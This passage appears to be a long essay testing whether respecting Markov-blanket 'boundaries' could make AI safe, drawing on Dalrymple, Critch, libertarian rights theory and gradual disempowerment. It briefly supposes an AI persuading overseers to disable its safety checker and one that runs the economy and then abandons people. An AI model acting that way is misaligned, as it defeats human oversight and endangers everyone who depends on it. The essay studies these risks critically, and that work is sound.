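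An older definition is closer to Critch's mathematics. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception using causal diagrams of games. Roughly, one player deceives another by intentionally causing them to believe something false that the first player does not believe. Here, a player believes something if they act as though they knew it was true. For example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. A weak defender would otherwise rather retreat, but the attacker attacks if he retreats and not if he stands firm. Standing firm is therefore worth 2 points to him and retreating is worth 1, so he bluffs, and the attacker acts as though the defender were strong. An AI could in principle detect this kind of belief from people's actions, without scanning their brains. The definition therefore combines naturally with the boundary criterion, although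 it leaves out pressure and honest persuasion.

### Honest arguments for terrible things

An AI might sincerely believe an argument, state it fairly and still persuade people to do something disastrous. The boundary criterion covers some of these cases because the resulting actions violate other people's boundaries. If an AI persuades a general to launch a nuclear missile, the missile pierces the boundaries of everyone in the city it hits, even though the AI's words did not pierce the general's. Dalrymple's test can count those deaths against the AI, provided the designers let it trace effects through another person's free decision.

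D'Alessandro imagines an AI that persuades humanity to die out by no longer having children. The AI might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could persuade or coerce the rest. But if everyone came to agree, nobody would need to coerce anyone, and no boundary would be crossed at any stage. He argues that this would still be a catastrophe, because a choice can be voluntary in some sense and yet tragic if people make it under bad enough conditions, as with many suicides. If the AI believed its own arguments, it would also pass Mariven's criterion. A version of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis that relied only on boundaries, a ban on deception and a supply of clean water would therefore be false.

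The more immediate danger is that an AI could persuade the people in charge of its safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk for the humans who audit a misaligned AI. In Dalrymple's scheme, people have to write the list of prohibitions and decide whether to keep the checker switched on. A powerful AI allowed to talk to them could argue, perhaps sincerely, that the checker was blocking a plan that would save millions of lives. If they switched it off, the AI's words would have crossed no boundary. Forbidding the AI to speak to those few people looks worth the drawbacks.

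## Can people be badly harmed when no boundary is crossed?

Suppose an AI burns the crops and empties the warehouses around a village, and the villagers starve although nothing has touched them. The infiltration can be zero, because the villagers learn that the food is gone in the ordinary way, by looking for it and feeling hungry. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* includes a short version of this case among its seven test cases. Dalrymple answered that destroying someone's food sources is almost surely not a violation.

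He didn't mean that an AI should be free to do it. He concluded that a safety plan also needs a few constructive goals, which are things the AI must supply or maintain, and he named clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. So he accepts that an AI can do terrible harm without crossing a boundary. The dispute is over how many such harms there are and whether a short list of goals can cover them.

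### Food, concrete and medicine

Dalrymple's judgment about food is hard to reconcile with his judgment that sealing a woman in her house with concrete probably is a violation. The concrete counts because a model of a typical person predicts that she can go out. Suppose the model gives a 95% chance that she leaves the house on any given day. Once she is sealed in, each day has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, under that model. A model that is free to take the concrete into account directly assigns no surprisal to her staying in. But a typical person can also find something to eat. If the first model gives a 99% chance that she eats on any given day, the first day without food has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. By this measure, destroying her food violates her boundary more than walling her in does.

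Dalrymple could reply that food comes from outside, so a bounded model is allowed to use the fact that she has eaten nothing, and will correctly predict that she wastes away. But she can also see and touch the concrete, and a model that used that fact would correctly predict that she stays at home. He seems to have assumed that a typical person can move freely, but not that they eat regularly. Someone else could assume both. Whoever chooses these assumptions is deciding what a normal human life contains, which is close to specifying values.

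Dalrymple said that withholding a cure is definitely not a boundary violation. A reader asked whether he was sure of this even if the disease is about to violate the patient's boundary and the cure would prevent it. Under his definition, withholding the cure is still not a violation, because the disease would have crossed the patient's boundary even without the AI.

An AI that defended boundaries would be required to cure only some diseases. Suppose it has drugs for two patients, one with pneumonia, caused by bacteria that got in from outside, and one with leukaemia, which began in her own bone marrow. The AI must treat the pneumonia but could ignore the leukaemia. No doctor would divide patients up this way. The distinction makes more sense in a plan to prevent extinction, since an infection can spread to everyone and leukaemia can't.

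### Harming what someone loves

Another commenter in the thread thought it easy to harm someone without crossing any of their boundaries, for instance by killing their family or isolating them. Killing someone's family crosses the family members' boundaries, so an AI that respects everyone's boundaries won't do it. The criterion leaves out the survivor's loss, but that omission would rarely change what the AI does.

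Isolation is a harder case. An AI could isolate the man by offering each of his friends a better job abroad or a more entertaining companion, which they might happily accept. Lakin replied to the commenter that such things probably do hurt most people emotionally, but that the hurt depends on the person's own interpretations and beliefs, which are flexible in principle. This reply keeps preferences out of the theory by making the man responsible for his own loneliness. One could accept that for one man, given how little the criterion is meant to guarantee, but it would be a strange reply if AI systems had isolated nearly everyone.

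In one case from the thread, a man called Steve has an enemy, Bob, who uses an AI to create and hurt minds that Steve would care about. Bob makes sure that Steve never finds out. Nothing that Steve thinks or does changes, so his boundary is intact by any of the proposed measures. Bob doesn't need to spy on Steve either, because he remembers enough about him to know which minds to create.

Philosophers disagree about whether something can be bad for a person if it doesn't affect their experience, so they would disagree about whether Bob has harmed Steve. The created minds suffer whichever view is right. Giving them protected boundaries of their own may not protect them, because Dalrymple's test compares the AI's action with its absence, and without the AI these minds would not exist. If the AI designed them to be in pain from the start, there was never an unharmed mind for the bounded model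 to describe.

### Moving the boundary outwards

Lakin replied differently to the food case, arguing that destroying someone's food could count as a violation if boundaries extend far enough to include property rights. The commenter answered that the food belongs to a farmer, not to the people who will eat it. An AI that burned the farmer's wheat would violate his property rights. But if he willingly sold his land to a company that covered it with data centres, no one's property rights would be violated and his former customers could still go hungry.

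Others in the thread wanted to extend boundaries to relationships. One commenter argued that a family or a friendship is a kind of larger being with its own boundary, which could explain what is wrong with isolating people. Lakin pointed out that many possible Markov blankets surround things nobody values, and the commenter agreed that the theory would have to weight the blankets differently. Somebody would have to choose those weights. Someone in the thread also noted that some relationships end without anyone involved considering it a failure. An AI that guarded the boundary of every marriage would obstruct divorces unless it also asked what the couple wanted.

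Evan Miyazono, who had reviewed a draft of Lakin's post, was less worried about this. Commenting on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he said that property and the sovereignty of communities may have several workable boundaries, and that people would have to choose among them by preference, culture and law. He saw this as an advantage because an AI could then follow the boundaries that the law already protects. He guessed that boundaries that don't require such a choice might be enough to preserve life. The food case suggests they aren't enough, because a person can starve to death without anyone crossing such a boundary.

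Extending a person's boundary to everything they care about would cover Bob's cruelty, but *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, a later post about Steve's predicament, explains why this can't work for everyone. Steve may care intensely about how an AI treats a historical monument, and others may care just as intensely and want the opposite. For an AI that takes its goals from billions of people, the post proposes a narrower extension, in which Steve's boundary would cover the decision about which preferences *about Steve* the AI adopts. Everyone can have this protection at once, because each person's boundary covers only the adoption of preferences about that person. The post's main reason for the extension is that a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find ways its designers had not foreseen, so the protection has to stop it from wanting to.

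The post calls this feature necessary but far from sufficient. Steve may still hate what happens to the monument. The feature also makes boundaries depend on preferences again, which Critch wanted to avoid. The AI has to recognise which preferences are about Steve and trace how it came to adopt them, and Steve's own wishes presumably decide which ones he lets through.

### An economy that people can no longer run

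Leventov imagines an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people have completely lost the ability to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. He says this would respect their boundaries and still be an evil, treacherous turn.

Dalrymple's answers support this objection. On the day the AI stops running the economy, it is only failing to help. Designers could avoid that conclusion by comparing everything the AI did with a world in which it never took over the economy and people could still feed themselves. This seems sensible, and it would also cover an AI that displaced a diabetic's pharmacist and then stopped delivering the insulin. But when the economy stops, people mostly lose food and medicine, and Dalrymple almost surely wouldn't count the loss of food as piercing a boundary.

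Lakin suggested, thinking aloud, that someone who makes a promise gives away a piece of themselves, so an AI that agreed to support people and then stopped would be stealing from them. The idea has some force where there is a promise. But a supplier that gives the 30 days' notice required by its contract hasn't broken one, even though 30 days is too short to relearn how to run a power grid. Treating a broken promise as a boundary violation also requires a theory of contracts, which the mathematics of Markov blankets doesn't provide.

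Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI planning to seize it. (One of them, Nora Ammann, was at ARIA, where Dalrymple ran Safeguarded AI.) Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because human work keeps those systems running. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and, with them, their influence as customers. Firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that don't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to their citizens, as has happened in some states funded by oil.

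In the milder version of this future, people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, the economy looks wealthy but people can't afford necessities, because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. As in the food case, people go without what they need, but here nobody has destroyed the supply.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen while every AI system correctly follows its own instructions, which is awkward for a rule applied to one system at a time. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs and several AI systems are available for each. If one system turned a job down, another would take it. Compared with what would have happened without it, each system has no effect, yet together they put the whole town out of work. Under Dalrymple's test, then, no one would be responsible, even if losing a livelihood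 counted as piercing.

The boundary criterion would help at some stages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have always needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and that an automated security force would remove this check. An AI that respected boundaries would restore part of the check by refusing to fire on a crowd or lock up protesters, but it would not help people whose government ignored them.

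*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. So far progress has continued, and there is some evidence that people lose skills they delegate. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that endoscopists who had worked with AI for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, when the AI was taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents its results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. This evidence falls far short of showing that humanity would forget how to farm, but it does show that dependence can begin quickly among highly trained people who chose to use a helpful tool.

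### What a list of necessities can do

Constructive goals deal well with starvation because a checker can measure calories, litres of clean water and oxygen in the air without knowing what any particular person wants. These goals do specify some human values, but nearly everybody shares them, so the concession is small. The goals also prevent the worse version of gradual disempowerment, provided that someone or something is responsible for meeting them when no single AI caused the shortage.

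Respecting boundaries would still allow the milder version, in which people survive but lose all say in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which receive food and shelter from systems they neither understand nor influence. These people could have plenty of clean water, food and air, with every boundary intact. Whether this would refute the deontic sufficiency hypothesis depends on what "existential safety" means. If it means only survival, this case doesn't refute it. But Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, and Dalrymple wanted more than an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

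Pursuing the goals could even deepen the dependence. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government supports its citizens by redistributing AI-generated wealth, they lose economic influence over it, and it gains economic leverage over them. An AI that supplied everyone's water would have the same leverage.

Designers could add the goal that people keep real control over their economy and government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But to decide which levels are acceptable, someone must judge how much power people should have, and which people should have it, and this is much more contested than the value of clean water.

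Lakin can also treat preserving boundaries as a necessary condition for safety. None of the counterexamples refutes that claim, because each shows only that preserving boundaries is not sufficient. But Dalrymple's checker has to decide which plans to allow, and a plan can meet a necessary condition and still starve everyone, so he needs a set of conditions that are jointly sufficient. Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* proposed boundaries as a minimal morality for early AI systems, and Dalrymple welcomed the post as a picture of his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency". Leventov, responding to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, doubted that any finite set of rules would ensure existential safety.

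If respecting boundaries is necessary but not sufficient for safety, then much of safety depends on the other conditions on the list, and the claim to have avoided specifying human values holds only for the part that boundaries cover. That would still be useful, because violence is a large part of what people fear from AI, and a designer who can rule it out without a theory of the good life has fewer values left to specify.

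### The kind master

D'Alessandro told Critch and Dalrymple that any theory like theirs would have to address the difference between non-interference and non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the difference with a master who has every legal right to whip his slaves but generally leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes with your choices, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to keep his master in a good mood becomes freer. Philosophical republicans find this absurd and say a person is free only if nobody has the *capacity* to interfere with them arbitrarily. Philip Pettit has done the most to develop this view.

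The boundary criterion is about non-interference, and only some kinds of it. Infiltration measures what gets in, so an AI that could enter everyone's mind tomorrow but has never entered anyone's scores zero. One could measure domination in the same spirit by taking the highest infiltration that the AI could cause with any action a open to it:

C = max over a of Infiltration(a)

An implant that could write 1 bit per step into someone's memory, but is switched off, has an infiltration of 0 and a C of 1 bit per step. A dentist with a drill also has a high C, so C should include only actions that nobody can effectively prevent or control. C would also miss the power to cut off someone's food, which needs a separate measure.

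Republicans have two main accounts of when power is controlled. On the first, rules that everyone concerned knows about must reliably constrain it. On the second, the people subject to it must control it themselves, as when a woman gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only if she gives a day's notice. Republicans avoid defining arbitrary power as unjust power because that would require a complete account of what is good for people. This suits the boundary project, because an inspector can study institutions and switches to find out whether people can overrule or replace an AI, without knowing what they would use that control for.

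Some critics reply that non-domination is just an obscure name for non-interference that people can count on. According to the encyclopedia, Pettit answers that a very kind master can also make his subjects secure but is still their master. Republicans want to make him less of a master by curbing his power or reducing his subjects' dependence on him.

Dalrymple imagined his night watchman as too powerful for anyone to overthrow, so it fails this test however gently it behaves. Sparrow (2023) argues more generally in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that if the only thing stopping a superintelligent AI from harming people is that it doesn't want to, they are its pets, even if it treats them kindly. He thinks this is a strong reason not to build one.

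Luck replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument. Luck also quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people should want to be the family pet. So non-domination is a contested value too, and adding it to the criterion means taking a side. But the comparison with God assumes perfect goodness, and nobody can be sure that a machine has it. Even someone who would happily live under a perfect master has a reason to want a way to remove a machine whose makers got something wrong.

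That ability has to exist in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access it needs to stop a system, yet find stopping it increasingly difficult because it lacks a workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, people who still have the relevant expertise, and tested transition procedures can all help prevent this by making an interruption less disruptive. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their capability, and occasional AI failures make them more capable. A country could try something similar by running its hospitals and power grid without AI for a few days each year. Leventov's AI could still stop work without crossing anyone's boundary, but people would have a much better chance of surviving the stoppage.

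## Would a strict rule forbid almost everything?

People who share a room breathe in a little of one another's carbon dioxide, and it enters their blood. At ordinary concentrations nobody can smell or feel it, so it changes the inside of the body by a route other than perception, which makes it a crossing. Faint exhaust fumes do the same, and a plane flying overhead adds a tiny chance of a much worse crossing.

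Commenting on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Miyazono asked which toxins, and how much of them, one person can feed another without violating a boundary. His examples were the carbon dioxide in his breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. He found it hard to think of one compelling rule that covers all three, but said the fault might be his own.

A rule against every boundary crossing that nobody has agreed to would forbid breathing near other people. The proposers don't want anything so strict. Critch's boundaries are approximate, and Dalrymple asks for scores *near* zero in a simplified model of the world, where one breath normally makes no difference. This solves the problem for crossings whose effects are always tiny, but not for those with a tiny chance of serious harm. Very rarely, a breath carries a virus that kills somebody, and any useful model of people has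 to include deaths.

### An itch and a kidney

Libertarian philosophers have had the same trouble with rights. Many of them hold that people own themselves, so each person has something like a property right over their own body. This explains why a hospital may not take a man's spare kidney, even to save a stranger, however much good it would do. The size of the loss is traditionally irrelevant too, so even stealing a pin violates someone's rights. Nozick, a libertarian himself, admitted that acts which merely risk crossing a boundary pose serious problems for the view.

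Peter Railton raised this problem in a 1985 essay on pollution. *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?* (Badhwar 2018) quotes his example of a gardener who sprays his lettuces with insecticide. The spray drifts next door, where a neighbour breathes it in and develops a nervous disorder. Railton argued that on Locke's view of rights the gardener has wrongfully crossed a boundary, even if he could not have foreseen the harm. People share an environment, so Railton thought it a mistake to picture them as owners of separate plots, free to do as they please on their own land and absolutely forbidden to affect anything beyond it.

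Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a milder pollutant that only makes people itch once a year. Driving, flying, mowing lawns and making toasters all release it. If the size of the harm is irrelevant, justifying one person's itch takes as much social good as justifying the taking of their kidney. The pollutant reaches a great many people, so no realistic benefit could justify releasing it. Much of the world's industry and transport would have to stop, perhaps along with most uses of fire.

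Rights meant to secure people's liberty would then leave them free to do very little. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes a joke by the left-wing anarchist Robert Paul Wolff that people with such strict rights would be lovely to look at but "unable to lift a finger".

### Repairs that Sobel rejects

Nozick's main repair was to let people cross some boundaries if they pay full compensation. Sobel finds much to like in this, but he thinks it fails in the cases it was meant to solve. He imagines someone like Howard Hughes, a very rich man with a dread of contamination, who would not accept any sum for slightly dirtier air. That one man could shut down a factory that everybody else wanted. And before modern transport, people who lit fires could not have reached everyone affected by the smoke to pay them.

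Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka suggest four exceptions, which a defender of self-ownership could adopt in any combination. An act might be permissible if

- it has only a very small chance of intruding on anyone,
- any harm would be trivial,
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or
- the benefits to others are enormous.

Sobel finds none of these adequate. If each infringement counts as heavily as the loss of a kidney, ordinary pollution infringes too many people's rights for its benefits to outweigh the infringements. Whether the polluter could foresee the harm affects how much we blame him, and in most troublesome cases he knows about the small risk anyway. An exception for trivial harm would leave people with no rights over trivial possessions such as pins.

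His objections to the exception for small chances matter most for AI. The exception would permit playing Russian roulette on a stranger if the gun had enough chambers, and a lottery that took organs from a few unlucky people. A tiny increase in risk would matter enormously if it crossed the threshold, but not at all if the total stayed below it. Many separate acts, each under the threshold, could together make harm almost certain without anyone infringing a right. The exception would also treat a risk to one person the same as an equal risk to each of a billion people, and would ignore whether the act was useful.

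In his own book, Otsuka protects people's bodies only against someone who intentionally uses them as a means. This rule allows drivers to emit exhaust fumes, because they aren't using anyone's lungs. But it also allows a man to blow up his house to rebuild it, even if he knows the blast will maim his neighbour. It would be a dreadful rule for AI because it would allow a system to kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, which is one of the oldest worries about powerful AI.

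Sobel would prefer to scale the protection to the harm, and he develops this proposal further in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*. For example, he suggests that an infringement causing N units of harm might need to produce at least 20N units of social good. Suppose a death counts as 1 unit and the loss of a kidney as 0.1. Taking a kidney by force then requires a benefit worth two lives, so a surgeon may not do it to save one person. The rule still permits borrowing a stranger's tennis racket to save a life, flying planes, and emitting faint pollution.

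But a large enough benefit can now justify any harm. On the same figures, an AI that expected its plan to save a million lives could kill 50,000 people to carry it out. Sobel accepts that his scale would make redistributive taxation much easier to justify, which many libertarians would oppose. A criterion meant to stop an AI from reasoning its way to mass killing can't let large benefits justify it. Designers could use the scale for small harms and a flat ban for severe ones. They would still have to decide where the ban starts, but a threshold somewhere between an itch and a lost kidney is much easier to accept than one at zero.

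### Elbow room

Badhwar defends self-ownership by arguing that its critics have misdescribed the right. On her account, an intrusion violates someone's rights only if the intruder intended it, or could have foreseen and avoided it. If the wind blows her into your house, she hasn't violated your rights. Sobel had argued that people may defend themselves even against harms that the other party can't foresee, which suggests that such harms threaten their rights. She answers that people may also defend themselves against tornadoes, which can't violate anyone's rights.

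Badhwar's main argument is that a right both protects a person from interference and leaves them free to act. Suppose a man putting out a dangerous fire accidentally sends a chip of stone flying, and it lightly flicks a stranger's hand a hundred yards away. If that violates the stranger's rights, nobody can exercise their own rights in a world with other people, and Badhwar says that a right nobody may ever exercise is not a right. A sensible account must therefore not count minor, unintended and unavoidable intrusions as violations.

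She draws here on Eric Mack, who calls this "elbow room". Mack relies on an English case from 1862, in which the court allowed neighbours to burn leaves and empty cesspools as long as they caused no more than annoyance. Doing the same things out of malice would not be allowed. Badhwar adds that new technology and knowledge can change what we consider a mere annoyance.

This seems right about neighbours, but it needs adjusting for AI. A very capable AI will foresee more of the harm it does, so the exception for unforeseeable harm protects it less than it protects Railton's gardener. Mack's elbow room also exists so that people with rights can live alongside one another. An AI that can't act may not have lost anything it was entitled to, so its designers could hold it to a stricter standard than a neighbour. But the people who wanted electricity from it have lost something. Sobel says that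 Mack's approach depends on what counts as paralysis. For an AI, that depends on how much people need it to do.

Warren also defends strict rights, but he distinguishes starting an aggressive act from raising the probability that someone will cross a boundary. An armed robber forcing his way into a house has started an aggressive act, while known robbers who meet for pizza have only raised the probability of a crossing. Warren rejects any definition of aggression based on a probability threshold.

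An AI that followed Warren's distinction wouldn't have to count tiny risks. But he concedes in a footnote that the distinction would not obviously justify banning drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. An AI that bred more infectious viruses only to study them would not be an aggressor, even though this is one of the first things a safety criterion ought to forbid.

### Ten billion safe acts

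D'Alessandro points out that absolute prohibitions create the same dilemma for AI. If an AI may do nothing that has any chance of causing serious harm, it may do almost nothing, because nearly every act has some such chance. Its designers could instead allow acts whose chance of harm is below a threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary, and critics can always call it too high or too low. Like a bare list of prohibitions, a threshold also can't rank two forbidden options, such as one with a 2% chance of killing everyone and one with a 90% chance.

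D'Alessandro quotes Barrington's list of requirements for a good theory. Such a theory would forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever the benefits, but would let the benefits justify small enough risks. It would also prefer less severe violations, stay sensitive to small probabilities, and put more important duties first. According to D'Alessandro, no theory has yet won wide acceptance or avoided problem cases.

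A threshold for each act also fails when there are enough acts. Suppose an AI takes ten billion actions a day across a country, such as switching railway signals and adjusting the water supply. Each has a one in ten billion chance of violating someone's boundary. The rule allows any act with a chance below one in a billion, so every act passes easily. If the acts are independent, the chance of a day without any violation is

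(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^(10¹⁰) ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

There is therefore a 63% chance of at least one violation every day, and the AI will commit about 365 a year on average.

If the acts are not independent, the average number of violations stays the same, but they may happen all at once. In the extreme case, every act relies on the same software, which has a one in ten billion chance each day of failing and making all ten billion acts go wrong. Days with any violation are then extremely rare, but one such day could end civilisation. A criterion meant to prevent extinction should treat this arrangement as worse than one with independent acts.

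Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, objected that Nozick judges each risky act in isolation. In ordinary life, everyone bears risks from many people at once and creates risks for others. Rabinowitz wanted public rules, judged by the overall result if everyone follows them, and probably democratic procedures for deciding who makes those rules.

For an AI, the equivalent would be a limit on the total risk from all its acts. Suppose people will tolerate a one in a thousand chance of any violation in a year. Divided equally among 3.65 trillion acts, this allows each act a chance of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Nobody could verify that for a single act, because the chance that the checker's own model is wrong is far larger, and the figure also depends on whose probabilities the checker uses. Engineers would have to test whole classes of acts and build in safeguards that work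 even when the model is wrong.

Separate budgets for separate AIs would not be enough either. If a thousand AIs each used up a yearly budget of a one in a thousand chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in a year would again be about 63%. Sobel distinguishes a limit on the risk each person may impose from a limit on the risk each person may have to bear. A limit on the risk people bear would solve this problem, but whether one AI could start a crane would then depend on the risks all the others had already imposed, and somebody would have to track each person's total.

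### Harms that nobody can foresee

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, reach an even more drastic conclusion from ordinary acts. Someone who drives to the supermarket for milk slightly delays other drivers. Some of those drivers will soon conceive a child, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. Assuming people have one child each on average, MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act that alters the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives has probably changed who is born. A single drive may not change who is born, but it creates a significant risk of doing so.

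The new person will in turn delay other people and cause or avoid accidents. As the effects spread, the trip for milk leads to some deaths and prevents others. Eventually there may be thousands of each.

Someone who judges acts only by their total results can treat these deaths and rescues as cancelling out. But many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons for helping. MacAskill and Mogensen ask them to imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls the dice gets $1 and, depending on the result, either saves a life or kills someone. Most people who hold these views would refuse to roll. Driving to the supermarket looks very similar, while someone who stays home only allows whatever deaths then occur. It seems to follow that everyone should do as little as possible.

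MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the views that lead to it. They think the best way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future.

The argument affects the boundary criterion because Dalrymple compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI had not acted. Suppose an AI sends out a delivery van, and decades later a man dies in a crash that would not have occurred if the van had stayed in the depot. Judged by actual outcomes, the delivery pierced his boundary, and almost anything else the AI might do would pierce someone's boundary too.

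Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, replies that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only if the act raises someone's risk, as judged beforehand. D’Alessandro agrees. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the roads in a given year. Nobody can tell whose chance goes up because the van left at 9:01 instead of 9:00, so everyone's stays at 1 in 10,000. An AI could therefore ask whether an act raises any particular person's chance of suffering a violation, given what is known when it acts.

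The dice are a harder case for this reply. If everyone is equally likely to be the person saved or the person killed, rolling the dice raises nobody's overall risk of death, but it seems wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a related defence, based on everyone's prospects before the act, and don't find it plausible. But an AI's designers need a workable rule more than a complete moral theory, and few real plans resemble the dice.

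Dalrymple's hypothesis also covers only a finite stretch of time, which excludes most of the remote effects but also any poison that takes longer to work. Unruh's reply doesn't help with pollution and planes, because they raise the risk to particular people by amounts we can estimate.

### A gunshot and a railway

Critch left open how to combine infiltration over time, and small crossings also make that choice harder. Suppose each step is a second and the period is a year (31,536,000 seconds). A gunman tosses a fair coin to decide whether to shoot a man, then shoots and kills him. Suppose this counts as 1 bit of infiltration in one second, and nothing else gets in all year. A woman lives near a railway, and vibrations too faint for her to feel leak 0.001 bits into her body every second.

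| Infiltration over the year | Gunshot | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Average (bits per second) | 0.00000003 | 0.001 |
| Maximum (bits in any second) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Total (bits) | 1 | 31,536 |

The gunshot's average score is about 30,000 times lower than the railway's. Any ceiling on the average low enough to stop an AI from committing the murder would therefore also stop it from running trains.

The maximum ranks the two correctly, and a ceiling of 0.01 bits would forbid the shot and allow the trains. But the maximum doesn't reflect how often crossings occur. An attacker who wounds someone once and one who does it every day can both score 1 bit. Once an AI has caused one crossing of that size, the maximum gives it no reason to avoid causing another.

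Slow leaks can also add up. At 8 bits per character, 31,536 bits is enough for about 3,900 characters of text. A device that kept below the ceiling could write more than a page into someone's memory over the year. A limit on the total would rule out the device, but also the trains, which leak just as many bits.

A discounted average, which gives later steps less weight, would reward delay. If the weight halved every month, a shooting a year from now would count for 1/4,096 as much as one today.

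Dalrymple's test handles the killing better if the model of a typical person stays fixed. Suppose the model gives even odds that a person will move in any given second. The dead man never moves, so the model loses 1 bit every second after his death, while a model that includes the shot loses nothing. If he dies halfway through the year, the loss averages 0.5 bits per second, 500 times the railway's figure.

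A yearly average still gives little weight to injuries that heal. An hour of torture at 1 bit per second averages about 0.0001 bits per second over the year, roughly a ninth of the railway's score. Designers could combine a maximum for sudden crossings with a running total for repeated ones. But an itch and a bullet can carry the same number of bits, so someone would still have to tell the AI how much worse the bullet is.

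## Who decides where a boundary lies?

A blind man walking with a white cane feels the kerb at the cane's tip. A robot that snatches the cane crosses his boundary if the boundary includes the cane, but only takes his property if the boundary ends at his skin. An AI that has to respect boundaries needs to know where his boundary lies.

People who doubt that boundaries are objective may mean one of three things. Some mean that boundaries are hard to find, because the data are poor or the calculation is too long. Others mean that there are too many of them, since a liver cell, a liver, a woman, her family and her country all have boundaries of some kind. Still others mean that a boundary depends on the observer's model, so two observers who describe the same street with different variables could put the blind man's boundary in different places without either making a mistake. Better instruments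 and faster computers would help with the first problem, but the other two require somebody to choose which boundaries to protect or which model to use.

### A burglar, a cat and an alarm

The neuroscientist Karl Friston used Markov blankets to mark the edges of living things well before Critch did. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch notes that a 2022 book Friston co-wrote divides up an organism almost exactly as he does, though he rejects its claim that organisms minimise surprise. Objections to Friston's blankets may therefore apply to Critch's too.

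In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) accuse Friston and his followers of confusing a model with the thing it models. They explain Markov blankets with a house alarm that responds to movement. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause the movement, and a power surge can also set off the alarm. Two neighbours have promised to phone the owner if they hear it. In this model, the Markov blanket of "movement" consists of its possible causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the alarm's other cause (the surge). Anyone who knows about those four learns nothing more about the movement from the phone calls.

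The blanket is a feature of the model, and a statistician can use it to identify which variables to ignore. A burglar, a cat, an alarm and a power surge clearly don't form the physical boundary of an object. Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of blanket a Pearl blanket, after Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the term "Markov blanket". They call a blanket that supposedly exists in the world a Friston blanket, and they argue that the success of Pearl blankets is no evidence for Friston blankets.

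One of Friston's simulations shows how the two get mixed up. Particles drifting in a fluid affect one another at short range and form a blob. Friston used a standard method to pick out the eight most densely connected particles, labelled them "internal", and traced their blanket. In a picture of the blob, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because when particles only affect their neighbours, the blanket around any of them is bound to consist of neighbours. They also object that Friston counted electrochemical influences but ignored the Newtonian forces in the same simulation without explaining why. Most importantly, he had to choose which particles were internal before he could find their blanket, and a different choice would have produced a different blanket.

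They conclude that a blanket is either a harmless statistical tool or marks a real edge only with the help of extra assumptions about the world, in which case those assumptions establish the edge. Critch is fairly open about taking the second option. He also requires a living system to have separate channels for perception and action, and a decision-making process that keeps this arrangement going. But his mathematics takes as given a division of the world into viscera, boundary and environment, and measures how well that division holds.

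Several published replies defend the blankets as real. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, argues that physics has to distinguish systems from their environments anyway, and that whether blankets are real depends on how it does so. *Bayesian realism and structural representation* (2022) also denies that using blankets to describe an organism's edges is illicit. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that a blanket can be a tool or a real edge but see a continuum between the two. Menary and Gillett (2022), however, in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, want a harsher verdict because they think neither kind of blanket settles where a mind ends.

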